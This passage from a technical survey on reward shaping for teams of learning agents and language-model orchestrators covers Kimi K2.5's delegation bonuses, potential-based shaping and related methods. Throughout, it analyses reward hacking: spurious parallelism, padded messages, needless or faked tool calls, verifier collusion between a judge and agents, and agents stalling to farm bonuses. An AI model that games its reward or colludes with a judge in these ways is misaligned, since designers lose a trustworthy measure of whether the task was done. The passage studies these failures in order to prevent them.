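Some good teamwork also involves no measurable influence. In the climbing game, two robots, A and B, earn 11 if both choose action 1 and 7 if both choose action 2. Suppose B sees A's choice before acting and always copies it. If A always chooses action 1, they earn the maximum of 11, but A's influence is zero because its choice never varies. If A chooses between the two actions with equal probability, the average task reward falls to 9 and the influence rises to 1 bit.

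Even a modest influence reward then changes A's best strategy. If each bit is worth 1 point, A does best by choosing the worse action about 6% of the time. At 2 points per bit, this rises to 20%. Fading the reward out would remove the problem, but Jaques and colleagues gradually increased its weight during training.

The usual reply is that an influence reward gets agents to affect each other, and the task reward then selects the effects that help. The maze with three doors supports this well, since weighting influence by its value eventually singled out the useful door. The β term in PIMAEX follows the same principle, and FlowMAS compares messages with the correct answer, which makes its synergy reward partly a task reward.

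The reply works better for some designs than others. Adding influence to the task reward lets an agent trade one for the other, as in the climbing game. Multiplying influence by a teammate's gain seems safer because it removes the reward for influence that brings the teammate no gain, but it can still reward an agent for influencing a teammate that would have done well anyway.

The task reward can't guide agents until they have earned it at least once. Until then, EDTI's agents valued each door by how much unexplored space lay behind it. They had time to try all three doors, but might not in a larger building with hundreds.

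## Rewarding delegation in teams of language models

An influence reward gives an agent credit for affecting the teammates it already has. In many teams of language models, the orchestrator also decides whether to have teammates, and a designer can reward it for delegating. The best-documented case is Kimi K2.5, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026.

### Training only the orchestrator

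Suppose a user asks for the three most popular video creators in each of 100 fields. An agent working alone would research the fields one after another, and its memory would fill with old search results. K2.5's orchestrator has two extra tools for such tasks. One creates a subagent with a name and a description of its role, and the other assigns a subagent a task. The subagents search at the same time, each with its own memory, and each returns a single message when finished.

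According to the *Kimi K2.5* technical report (Kimi Team, 2026), Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and ran the subagents on fixed earlier versions of the model. The orchestrator therefore learned to use the subagents much as it would learn to use a search engine. Moonshot froze them partly because of credit assignment, since a subagent can do its part perfectly even if the final answer is wrong, or return nonsense that the orchestrator ignores on its way to a right answer. Freezing the subagents removes the need to divide credit among them, which is what methods based on Shapley values or single messages try to do.

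The other reason was stability. If the subagents were learning too, an instruction that worked earlier might later fail, like Robot C's plan to take the top floor. Moonshot did change the subagents at least once, starting with small models to save computation and later switching to larger ones. But between changes, any improvement in the results had to come from the orchestrator or from luck.

The drawback is that the subagents never learn to be good subagents. For example, they can't learn which details the orchestrator needs in their final message.

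### Serial collapse

Kimi, the Moonshot team behind the model, describes serial collapse, in which the orchestrator does all the work itself, as a common failure.

A task reward alone could teach an orchestrator to stop delegating, just as it teaches an unskilled Robot C to stay in the entrance hall. An orchestrator that hasn't yet learned to write clear subtasks does worse when it delegates, so training makes delegation rarer, and delegation may disappear before the orchestrator gets better at it.

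Once that has happened, the orchestrator has little chance to recover. K2.5's training algorithm, like the one in *s³*, learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing about delegation if the orchestrator doesn't delegate in any of them. Zhang points out that, more generally, records of past runs can't show what a new subagent would have contributed at a given moment unless the orchestrator has sometimes created one and sometimes not in comparable situations, or the designer makes strong assumptions.

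One solution is to try both choices deliberately. *E³-Orch* (2026) also trains an orchestrator with frozen helpers, but it branches at the orchestrator's decisions and compares the results of each alternative. Moonshot instead rewarded its orchestrator for delegating.

### Two bonuses

K2.5's orchestrator learns from a weighted sum of three terms:

reward = task outcome + λ₁ × bonus for creating subagents + λ₂ × bonus for finished subtasks

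The first bonus encourages the orchestrator to keep delegating while it is still learning to do so well. But it can also encourage *spurious parallelism*, in which an orchestrator creates many subagents without meaningfully dividing the work. Moonshot considers this reward hacking and added the second bonus to prevent it.

The published formula doesn't include the weights. The table shows how the terms could interact if the orchestrator earned 0.01 for each subagent and up to 1 for the share of subtasks finished.

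| What the orchestrator does | Task outcome | Creation bonus | Finishing bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Gives 10 subagents useful subtasks, and 9 finish | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Gives 100 subagents vague subtasks, and 10 finish | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Gives 100 subagents trivial subtasks, and all finish | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Without the finishing bonus, the vague subtasks would earn 1.3 and the useful ones 0.8. With the bonus, the useful subtasks earn more than the vague ones, but trivial subtasks earn the most. How serious this is depends on what counts as finished. *Kimi K2.5* refers to successful completion, which suggests some check. Zhang interprets the bonus as a reward for subagents that reach the end of their run, which a subagent could do without achieving anything.

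Accounts of the first bonus differ too. The technical report calls it an "instantiation reward", meaning a reward for creating subagents. Zhang describes it as a reward for speedup over working serially, and Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* describes it as a reward for true parallelism. Creating subagents that then sit idle would earn a reward for creation but not one for speedup. The technical report is probably the best guide.

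Moonshot *annealed* both bonuses, gradually reducing their weights to zero during training. The reward then depends only on the task outcome, and useful delegation earns the highest reward in the table, 0.7. The theory of reward shaping explains when removing a bonus restores the original goal, but Moonshot hasn't published its annealing schedule, and Zhang found no principled method for choosing one.

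*E³-Orch* rewards task performance, low cost and plans that are well formed and executable, rather than the number of subagents. An orchestrator could still write a well-formed, executable plan that doesn't help with the task, but each unnecessary subagent would add to the cost and so lower the reward.

### Critical steps

Moonshot also changed how it counted the orchestrator's work. If a limit applied to the total number of steps, delegation would save nothing, since four agents taking 30 steps each use as many steps as one agent taking 120. Moonshot therefore limits *critical steps*, which count only the slowest subagent in each stage:

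critical steps = sum over stages of [ orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent in that stage ]

Suppose a task needs 120 steps of searching and one step to write the answer. An orchestrator that delegates also needs one step to assign the work.

| Who does the searching | Total steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator alone | 121 | 121 |
| Four subagents with 30 steps each | 122 | 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 |
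| Four subagents with 90, 10, 10 and 10 steps | 122 | 1 + 90 + 1 = 92 |
| Four subagents with 30 steps each, and 20 pointless ones with 5 each | 222 | 1 + 30 + 1 = 32 |

Splitting the work evenly saves 89 critical steps, while the lopsided split saves only 29. Under a limit of 100 critical steps, either team would finish, but the orchestrator alone would not.

In the last row, the 20 pointless subagents nearly double the total work but add no critical steps, because they finish before the slowest useful one. Zhang writes that critical steps penalize this kind of padding, which seems too strong. Padding gains nothing from this measure alone, but it still increases the reward while the creation bonus lasts.

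### Tasks that one agent can't finish

The limit matters only if the tasks are long enough to reach it, so Moonshot wrote training tasks that a single agent would struggle to finish. Some required searching many independent sources. Others required following several lines of reasoning and combining them late, analyzing long documents, or downloading many files. None of the prompts included an instruction for the orchestrator to work in parallel.

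The tasks and the step limit may explain much of the delegation that the bonuses seem to have produced. If an agent working alone runs out of steps, delegation raises the task reward, so the orchestrator has a reason to delegate even after the bonuses are gone. Agents in *s³* learned to share their numbers in a similar situation, without an orchestrator or a reward for sharing.

Moonshot reports that accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training. It doesn't report a training run without the bonuses, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the bonuses were necessary, only sped up training, or made no difference. The only support K2.5 gives to the claim that task rewards fail to produce internal structure is that Moonshot considered serial collapse enough of a problem to add a bonus against it.

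### The swarm against a single agent

Moonshot calls the orchestrator and its subagents a swarm. *Kimi K2.5* compares the swarm with the same model working alone on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts on the web) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts from many sources) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

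These figures compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the reward terms contributed. The swarm had a trained orchestrator, but it also had more agents, more memory and a larger step budget. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each subagent 100, so a swarm with ten subagents could take more than a thousand in total.

Memory seems to explain most of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp. The single agent could hold 256,000 tokens, and Moonshot counted every question on which it exceeded this limit as a failure. When Moonshot let the agent discard its history and continue, its score rose from 60.6 to 74.9, which closed 14.3 points of the 17.8-point gap with the swarm. The remaining 3.5-point gap is based on one run of each system.

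The speed results are better evidence that delegation was useful. On WideSearch, the swarm reached the same accuracy as the single agent in a third of the time or less, and in under a quarter of the time at the highest accuracy target. This doesn't mean the swarm did less work, since Moonshot AI warns users that swarm tasks consume significantly more credits than standard ones.

The technical report also describes a varied group of specialists that "emerges organically", in which the orchestrator creates subagents with titles such as physics researcher and fact checker. Moonshot supports this with a word cloud of the roles. The word cloud doesn't show that the subagents divided the labour, because a fact checker may have done nothing that a physics researcher wouldn't have done. A fairer test would keep the subtasks and shuffle the role descriptions.

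Moonshot could measure what the bonuses contribute by training two orchestrators on the same tasks, one with the bonuses and one without, and testing both with the same subagents and limits.

### What later Kimi models reveal

Moonshot released K2.6 in April 2026 and raised the maximum number of subagents from 100 to 300. Verdent, a software vendor, says Moonshot hasn't disclosed what it changed in training. Verdent also reports that the new swarm scored 7.9 points higher on BrowseComp than K2.5's, which would make its score 86.3. The Decoder's *Open-weight Kimi K2.6 takes on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6* gives a BrowseComp score of 83.2, apparently for K2.6 without the swarm. If so, the swarm improved the score by only about three points.

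Kimi (2026) reports that the next model, K3, released in July, scored higher still on BrowseComp, at 90.4. It apparently did so without delegating, using a context window of a million tokens and no other help with memory. K3 is also larger and generally stronger, so memory can't explain the whole improvement. Even so, by July a single agent could provide some of what a swarm had offered in January. A designer who rewards delegation because it helps today's model may be training a habit that the next model doesn't need.

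The launch post for K3 mentions an analysis that used more than 20 subagents at once but describes no reward for delegation. *Kimi K3*, a summary of the model's technical report in the newsletter arxiviq, doesn't mention one either. It describes separate reinforcement learning for general, agentic and coding tasks, followed by training that combines the results in one model. Kimi attributes K3.1 Pro, announced in October, to much more computation after the initial training and joint reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains. Moonshot's help page still explains the swarm, which now runs on K3, in terms of the three original rewards. It isn't clear whether Moonshot used them to train K3 or the page just repeats the explanation for K2.5.

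### More subagents without more speed

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems of eight kinds, from downloading files to exploring an unknown map for treasure. All the orchestrators chose their subagents from the same pool of models. The orchestrators could not use tools or solve the problems themselves, so they had to delegate. The test therefore measures how well a model delegates, but not whether it would choose to.

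Gao and colleagues measured the *parallelism rate*, which is the average number of subagents running at once, and the *parallelism gain*, which is the time the work would have taken if done one piece at a time, divided by the time it actually took. K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer subagents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. The researchers attribute such differences to how well the orchestrator avoids waiting and repeated work.

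This is what one would expect from the critical-steps example. If every step takes the same time, the four balanced subagents have a gain of 122 / 32 ≈ 3.8 and the four unbalanced ones a gain of 122 / 92 ≈ 1.3. But pointless work also raises the gain. The team with 20 pointless subagents has a gain of 222 / 32 ≈ 6.9, because a single agent would have needed time for the pointless work too. Parallelism gain would therefore be a poor reward. A designer who wanted to reward speed would do better to compare the team with a single agent that does only the necessary work.

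K2.5 also had low accuracy in this test, averaging 32.8 across the eight kinds of problem. That placed it ninth out of ten models, while GPT-5.4 came first with 50.5. K2.5 came second in tracing the causes of system failures and in the treasure hunt, although every model scored poorly on both. In wide search, which Moonshot had trained it for, it scored 12.1 against GPT-5.4's 38.7. K2.5 had trained with different tools and subagents, so the result doesn't show that its training failed. It may reflect a drawback of freezing the subagents, if an orchestrator learns to manage one particular kind of subagent and then does worse with others.

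Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that Gao and colleagues tested both alone and as an orchestrator. It averaged 23.8 alone and 33.1 with subagents, some of which could be other models. But delegation lowered its score from 40.1 to 34.3 on tasks that involved downloading batches of files, even though these tasks are about the easiest to divide.

Gao and colleagues had a language model score how well each orchestrator divided the task, delegated the parts and combined the subagents' results. Combining results consistently scored lowest. Neither of K2.5's bonuses rewards this skill, because the orchestrator has earned both by the time the subagents finish. Zhang also treats combining results as a separate decision from when to start a subagent, which one to choose, how to communicate and when to stop. Zhang found no method up to May 2026 that explicitly trained the decision to stop.

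Better prompts, as well as rewards, can improve an orchestrator. Gao and colleagues also extracted lessons from earlier runs and added them to the orchestrator's prompt, which improved results on several kinds of task without further training.

### Eight families of reward

Spurious parallelism is one of several exploits that designers of language-model teams have to consider. Zhang's survey sorts the rewards for such teams into eight families and lists the main risk of each.

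| Family | What earns the reward | Typical exploit or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Shared outcome | the team's success | idle agents get the same credit as the rest |
| Individual | an agent's own success | agents favour subtasks they can already solve |
| Role | meeting the standards for a role | the standards for different roles don't fit together |
| Process | each step, as scored by a rule or a trained model | unnecessary steps |
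| Tool use | successful tool calls | needless calls or faked successes |
| Debate or verifier | a judge's score for a message | padded messages, or a judge that drifts with the agents |
| Orchestration | speed or finished subtasks | spurious parallelism |
| Hybrid | a weighted sum of the others | one term drowns out the rest |

Most of the larger systems that Zhang emphasizes, including K2.5, use hybrid rewards. Their designers set the reward weights by hand, and Zhang found no system that adjusts them automatically during training.

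Padded messages and needless tool calls both arise when the designer rewards something that usually accompanies good work and the agents learn to produce more of it. If a judge gives partial credit for useful points, an agent can write a longer message to raise its chance of including more of them. If every successful search earns 0.1 and a correct answer earns 1, ten searches for the same fact earn as much as the answer. Two of the systems in the survey, MATPO and Agent Lightning, address needless tool calls by making the reward for a tool call depend on whether the task succeeds. This removes the reward for useless searches in failed runs, though successful runs could presumably still include some.

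A drifting judge is harder to notice. When the judge is a language model from the same family as the agents, the two can change together until a high score no longer indicates good work. Zhang calls this verifier collusion, though it need not be intentional. Most available remedies can detect the drift but not prevent it. CriticLean, one of the exceptions, trains its judge against Lean, a program that checks formal proofs and doesn't change with the agents. This works well for mathematics, but no such checker exists for market reports or literature reviews.

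Zhang also noticed that MALT and SHARP, which use many auxiliary rewards, typically report smaller gains over their own baselines than Dr. MAS and Puppeteer, which use few. Richer shaping may bring smaller gains because every added reward gives the agents something else to exploit. Zhang offers this only as a hypothesis, because the methods have never been compared on the same tasks and against the same baselines.

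There are good reasons to doubt that adding more rewards makes the gains smaller. Most of Dr. MAS's gain on search tasks came from repairing one team's breakdown, which would produce a large gain however many rewards a method used. Designers may also add more rewards when a problem is hard, and gains on hard problems would be smaller anyway. Within SHARP, adding a second kind of credit seemed to help slightly. A proper test would add one reward at a time to the same team and record both the score and any new ways the team exploits the rewards.

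## Adding a reward without changing the goal

Suppose two robots have to exchange two messages before they can open a door together. Opening it ends the episode and earns the team a task reward of 1. The robots rarely talk, so the designer adds a team bonus of 0.2 for every message. They can send one message per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. If they send two messages and open the door on the third step, their return is

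0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.19

If they never stop talking, it is

0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2.0

Under this reward, the best policy is to leave the door shut.

If the bonus is above 0.1, talking forever is worth more to the robots than the reward of 1 for opening the door. This threshold equals 1 − γ, so it falls to 0.01 at a discount factor of 0.99. A designer who raises the discount factor, perhaps because the task is long, therefore makes a fixed bonus more likely to exceed the threshold.

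*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes two early cases from single-agent learning. A soccer robot that earned a reward for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. An agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a reward for moving toward a goal, but it rode in small circles and never reached it.

### Paying for a change in potential

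Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its *potential*, which should be higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

bonus = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

Agents gain by moving to a better state and pay when they leave it. Over an episode of *N* steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

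[γΦ(*s₁*) − Φ(*s₀*)] + γ[γΦ(*s₂*) − Φ(*s₁*)] + γ²[γΦ(*s₃*) − Φ(*s₂*)] + … = γ^*N* Φ(*s_N*) − Φ(*s₀*)

In the sum of the bonuses, every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel. If the final potential is zero, the total is −Φ(*s₀*). The agents can't change the starting state, so the bonus can't make one policy better than another.

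In the message example, let the potential be 0 at the start, 0.2 after one message, 0.4 after two or more, and 0 once the door is open.

| Step | Potential | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 0 → 0.2 | 0.9 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.18 |
| Second message | 0.2 → 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Any further message | 0.4 → 0.4 | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.04 |
| Opening the door | 0.4 → 0 | 0 − 0.4 = −0.4 |

The robots still get a quick reward for their first two messages. But sending two messages and then opening the door now returns 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.16 + 0.81 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.81, and talking forever returns 0. The robots would earn the same returns with no bonus.

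The potential also has to be zero when time runs out. Suppose the potentials were 1 and 2 instead of 0.2 and 0.4, and every episode stopped after three steps. If the potential were not set to zero at the end, the robots would get a return of about 1.46 for sending a third message, compared with 0.81 for opening the door. Forbes and colleagues credit Grześ (2017) with the fix of setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode.

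Ng and colleagues suggest using the value of each state under the best policy as its potential, when the designer knows those values. Here they are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Every correct step then earns exactly 0, including the task reward, while a pointless third message immediately earns −0.1, so the robots would only need to look one step ahead. But a designer who knows these values has already solved the task, so in practice the potential is a rough guess based on distance or on subgoals such as the two messages.

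Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that, for several common algorithms, such a bonus has the same effect as using the potential as the agent's first estimate of each state's value. The potential therefore guides the agent early in learning, but the agent can revise these estimates with experience.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any bonus without this form can change the best policy in some environment, though not necessarily in every one. For example, a flat bonus of 0.05 per message leaves opening the door as the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the changes that are safe in a given task. But the designer has to know the task well to use them, since a limit like the threshold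 of 0.1 depends on the door being worth 1.

### Several agents learning at once

When several agents learn, the best policy for one depends on what the others do. Theorists therefore look at *Nash equilibria*, in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proved that potential-based bonuses leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, however many agents receive them.

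If every other agent's policy is fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem. The bonus shifts the return of all its policies by the same amount, so its best response does not change. This is true for each agent, even if the agents have different potentials.

However, the bonus can change which equilibrium the agents reach, because it changes how they explore and so what all of them experience. Devlin and Kudenko report that in earlier applications, agents with potential-based bonuses were more likely to reach a better equilibrium. A misleading potential could presumably make a worse one more likely. Unlike the difference reward, potential-based bonuses don't require a formula for the team's score.

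A potential can't help in the original climbing game, which has equilibria at 7 and 11, because the game lasts one step. Every pair of actions leads from the same starting state to an end with zero potential, so every pair earns the same bonus. A potential could help if the robots instead walked to one of three positions and could see each other on the way. One that rises as both approach position 1 would encourage them to try for 11 together, but the theorem also permits one that rises near position 2, which would steer them to 7.

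*Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) extended the result to potentials that change during training. An earlier paper by Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko, *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice*, tested shaping for teamwork in KeepAway, a simulated soccer exercise in which one team tries to keep the ball from another. They gave players bonuses to encourage them to keep a minimum distance from teammates and take on particular roles, and found that such shaping can speed up learning. These bonuses reward internal structure, but in theory they add no new equilibria.

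### Why novelty and influence rewards don't fit

One way to recognize a potential-based bonus is to add up the bonuses an agent receives around a loop. If a robot returns to the state it started from, and discounting is slight, these bonuses nearly cancel. A robot that earns a novelty reward for each room receives more reward on every lap, though less each time. The novelty reward depends on the robot's record of visits, which has changed even though the robot is back where it started.

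The social influence reward fails the same test. If Robot B copies Robot A 90% of the time, A can earn 0.53 bits at every step even if the pair makes no progress on the task. At a discount factor of 0.9, that adds up to 5.3 over an endless episode. The reward also depends on both robots' policies, so the same move between states can earn different amounts at different points in training. Forbes and colleagues note that hardly any intrinsic reward can be written as a function of a single move between states.

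### Paying the bonus and taking it back

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such rewards into a potential-based form with a method called *potential-based intrinsic motivation* (PBIM). PBIM gives the bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts all the bonuses given so far, scaled up to undo the discounting.

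The robots collect the flat bonus of 0.2 for each of two messages. When they open the door, they lose 0.2 / 0.81 + 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.47. Discounted to the start, that loss is 0.38, which equals the discounted value of the two bonuses, so the return is 0.81 again. If they talk through a 20-step episode instead, they collect 19 bonuses and then lose 12.8.

The proof assumes only that the bonus never depends on what the agent does later. Most novelty and curiosity rewards satisfy this assumption, and the social influence reward seems to as well. Empowerment doesn't, because it measures what the agent could still do.

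PBIM helps only until the agent learns to predict the deduction. An agent that could predict it from the start would ignore the bonus, because the deduction cancels the bonus in the long run. The deduction is harder to learn when it comes at the very end of an episode, but the agent then also learns to expect a penalty there, which is unhelpful if reaching the goal ends the episode. A normalized version therefore subtracts the average bonus at each step, so that the final deduction is about zero on average.

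In their later paper, Forbes and colleagues generalize the method to *generalized reward matching* (GRM). GRM can deduct each bonus after a chosen delay instead of at the end, as long as it deducts every bonus exactly once and never before giving it. They prove that GRM covers every potential-based bonus that preserves the best policies.

In the main test, one agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal for a reward of 1. It also received a bonus for visiting places, which shrank with each visit in the same episode. With the plain bonus, an agent could collect more reward by delaying, for example by turning left and right on the spot. The table shows the setting in which the bonus most often changed the best policy, with GRM and PBIM in their normalized versions.

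| Bonus | Training steps before the agent reliably reached the goal | Steps to the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | – |
| Plain | 6.07 million | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 1.26 million | 51.2 |
| GRM, delay of 10 steps | 1.19 million | 38.0 |
| GRM, delay of 1 step | 1.67 million | 37.5 |

PBIM without normalization is also guaranteed to preserve the best policy, but that doesn't ensure the agent will find it, and in this setting the agent never learned the task. With a smaller bonus and a lower discount factor, the agent with the plain bonus learned faster than the one with PBIM. The agent with no bonus found the shortest routes but took the longest of the three to learn them. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

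In the other tests, agents walked along a cliff edge. On the short cliff, the bonus was only a distraction, and the normalized conversions mostly removed that distraction. The researchers then built a cliff 50 tiles long to make exploration necessary, but in the later paper, agents with no bonus were still among the best performers.

A comparison table in that paper marks PBIM as suitable for multi-agent systems, although the proofs and tests in both papers involve only one agent. The proofs probably extend to several agents, because the deductions cancel each agent's bonuses in every episode, whatever its teammates do, so no agent's total return changes. It is less clear whether the converted bonus would still help a team learn, because agents whose teammates are also changing may take longer to work out which rewards will be cancelled.

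### Potentials that depend on what the agent has learned

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, object that PBIM takes back a reward for information as if the information became worthless when the episode ended. An agent that has learned how a door works still knows it in the next episode. They therefore include everything the agent has experienced since training began in the state, which makes the problem a *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* (BAMDP). A potential can then depend on what the agent has learned.

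Their first theorem shows that in meta-learning, where one algorithm trains another to learn well, adding any potential of this kind leaves the best learning algorithm unchanged. In a test with two slot machines that paid out 10% and 90% of the time, a direct reward for pulling the first machine that paid out produced a learner that stuck with that machine for too long. When the number of those pulls was used as a potential instead, training was faster and still reached the best strategy.

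The second theorem covers ordinary training and needs a stricter condition. The potential must have an upper limit and never fall during training. It must therefore level off eventually, and from then on no policy can gain more than a tiny amount from the bonus. The policy with the highest combined return will then be almost the best for the task. But early in training, the bonus can still favour a different policy.

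Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with 100 levers, one of which gives a reward of 10. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried. At a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that has tried 50 levers gets a bonus of 0.9 × 51 − 50 = −4.1 for pulling a new one and 0.9 × 50 − 50 = −5 for pulling an old one, so the bonus favours a new lever by 0.9. Once the agent has tried them all, every pull gets a bonus of −10, so the bonus no longer affects its choice. Agents with this bonus tried more levers and still settled on the rewarding one, while agents with a bonus for varied behaviour kept switching away from it.

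A more demanding test was Mountain Car, in which a car must back up one side of a valley to build enough momentum to climb the other. A direct reward for distance from the valley floor helped at first, but the agent later learned to avoid the goal so that it could keep collecting the reward. Using the same distance as an ordinary potential did not cause this problem, but it did not help the agent learn either, possibly because the car was penalized for rolling back down. When the potential was a smoothed version of the greatest distance reached so far, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner and did not exploit the bonus. In a toy world with eight states, a converted form of the curiosity reward also stopped drawing the agent to noise.

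These theorems cover one learner. For teams, a count of the joint positions visited so far would fit the condition, because the count never falls and the two robots with buttons can visit at most 10,000. Influence fits less well, because it can fall whenever a policy changes. A designer could use the highest influence so far as the potential, but this would reward agents for reaching a new high, not for maintaining it.

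| Method | What the bonus can depend on | Main condition | Does the proof cover several learners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | the state, and in later work the time | zero potential at the end of an episode | yes, for Nash equilibria |
| PBIM and GRM | anything up to the present | no dependence on later actions | no |
| BAMDP shaping in ordinary training | everything since training began | a potential that never falls and has a limit | no |

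### Structure that the task doesn't reward

All these methods are designed to preserve the task's ranking of solutions, which limits how much they can influence a team's internal structure. Suppose three robots find the missing person equally often whether they divide the floors or move together. A potential that is higher when the robots are on different floors could lead them to divide the floors, and they would then have no reason to stop doing so.

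Suppose the convoy succeeds 95% of the time and the divided team 94%. The designer may still prefer the divided team, perhaps because it copes better when a robot breaks down. A policy-preserving bonus can't make dividing the floors the best policy. The robots might still end up dividing them, but only if that was already an equilibrium, meaning that no robot would gain by changing its behaviour alone. The outcome with a payoff of 7 in the climbing game is an equilibrium of this kind.

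The claim that task rewards fail to produce internal structure therefore covers two different problems. In some cases, structure would raise the task reward, but the agents don't find it. Potential-based bonuses suit this problem well and leave little new to exploit. In other cases, the best solutions don't contain the structure, so a designer who wants it has to change the objective.

This brings back the risk of reward hacking. A permanent bonus of 0.02 per episode for using different floors would be enough to make the divided team score higher than the convoy. But if the designer gave 0.02 at every step instead, three robots could stand on different floors for 100 steps, search nothing and collect a reward of 2, ignoring discounting. It may be safer to put the reason for wanting a division of labour into the task. If robots sometimes break down during training, a division of labour that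 survives breakdowns will raise the task reward, and nobody has to define and measure it. This still changes the objective, but the new objective is closer to what the designer cares about.

### Annealing, capping and constraints

Designers without a suitable potential can instead gradually reduce an ordinary bonus to zero, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2.5's rewards for delegation. Forbes and colleagues describe a method by Behboudian and colleagues (2022) that preserves the best policy in this way, since only the task reward is left at the end. However, the agents then do part of their training without the bonus.

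Annealing the bonus restores the original objective but doesn't undo what agents have already learned. If the message bonus falls from 0.2 to 0 at a steady rate, talking forever remains the best policy for the first half of training. After that, opening the door is better. But robots that have never opened it don't know what it earns, and if they have also stopped exploring, they may keep talking. A team can also stay in whichever equilibrium the bonus favoured. Continuing to train with some exploration after the bonus has gone is therefore worthwhile.

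Another option is to cap the bonus. If only the first two messages count, talking forever earns 0.38, while opening the door after two messages earns 1.19. The cap has to apply to the episode's total, because limiting the bonus for each message to 0.2 would still allow a return of 2.0 from talking forever.

A capped bonus can change the best policy too. Suppose the robots could open the door immediately, without talking, for a return of 1. Sending two pointless messages first would raise their combined return to 1.19 but lower their task return to 0.81. The cap guarantees that the best policy under the combined reward gives up no more task return than the largest possible bonus, here 0.38.

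A constraint like EFXplorer's instead lets agents earn as much bonus as they can while keeping their task return above a set level. If that level is 0.7, the robots can send one unnecessary message, which leaves a return of 0.729, but not two, which would leave 0.656. Chen and colleagues (2022) automatically raise the weight of an exploration reward where it helps and lower it elsewhere. Forbes and colleagues object that this method needs extra networks and settings and doesn't guarantee that the best policies stay the same.

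Constraints are also hard to use early on, when a team has never succeeded and there is no task return to protect. But they let the designer decide in advance how much task return the team may give up for the structure. For example, the robots that succeed 95% of the time in convoy could divide the floors as much as possible, provided they still succeed at least 94% of the time. For a bonus meant to be permanent, this seems better than annealing, which would remove it, or a weighted sum, which makes the loss in task return hard to predict.

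### Letting a language model write the bonus

In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (March 2026) warn that misspecified auxiliary rewards in cooperative learning can lead agents to hoard resources or favour their own subtasks while contributing little to the team's goal. They note that potential-based shaping avoids this in theory, but someone still has to design a good potential function.

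In this method, a language model writes the auxiliary rewards as short programs. Automatic checks reject programs that don't run properly, and the system limits the size of each program's output. The system then trains a new team with each program and selects the best one by task reward alone. The language model receives the results and some measures of coordination from the first batch of four programs before it writes a second batch of four.

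The tests used four kitchens from Overcooked, where two agents receive a reward of 20 for each soup they deliver. The table shows the average task reward per episode.

| Kitchen | Task reward only | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Agents must pass each other ingredients | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Circular corridor | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Agents have different access to supplies | 231 | 322 | 381 |

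The largest relative gains came where agents could easily block or fail each other. In the circular corridor, the team trained on the task reward alone hardly improved. In every kitchen, the agents' actions also became more statistically dependent on each other from batch to batch. This is only modest evidence of better coordination, because the language model received that measure as feedback and agents can depend on each other in ways that don't help the team.

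Choosing programs by task reward is a sensible safeguard. A program that rewarded robots for talking forever would lose because the robots would open no doors. But this safeguard can only catch problems that appear during the trial, which lasted 21 rounds of training. In Mountain Car, the reward for distance looked helpful at first and only later led the agent to avoid the goal. Limiting the size of each output doesn't solve this either, since small rewards can add up over a long episode.

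Urgun and Gungor never trained a team on a deliberately misspecified reward, so the study doesn't show how often such rewards do harm or how reliably the selection would reject them. The comparison also favours their method, which kept the best of eight attempts in each kitchen, while the baseline seems to have had one. The reported variation is between test episodes, not training runs. A fairer baseline would be the best of eight teams trained on the task reward alone.

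## Checking trained teams for reward hacking

Choosing auxiliary rewards by their effect on the task reward, as Urgun and Gungor do, works only if the task reward measures success. Designers need some test of whether a team has succeeded, and agents can learn to pass the test without doing the task. Suppose the three search robots earn 1 when a heat detector registers a warm body, but a hot radiator also sets it off. If Robot A discovers this and radios the radiator's location to its teammates, the team can earn the full reward without finding anyone, even though it receives no auxiliary rewards.

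### Tests that agents can pass without succeeding

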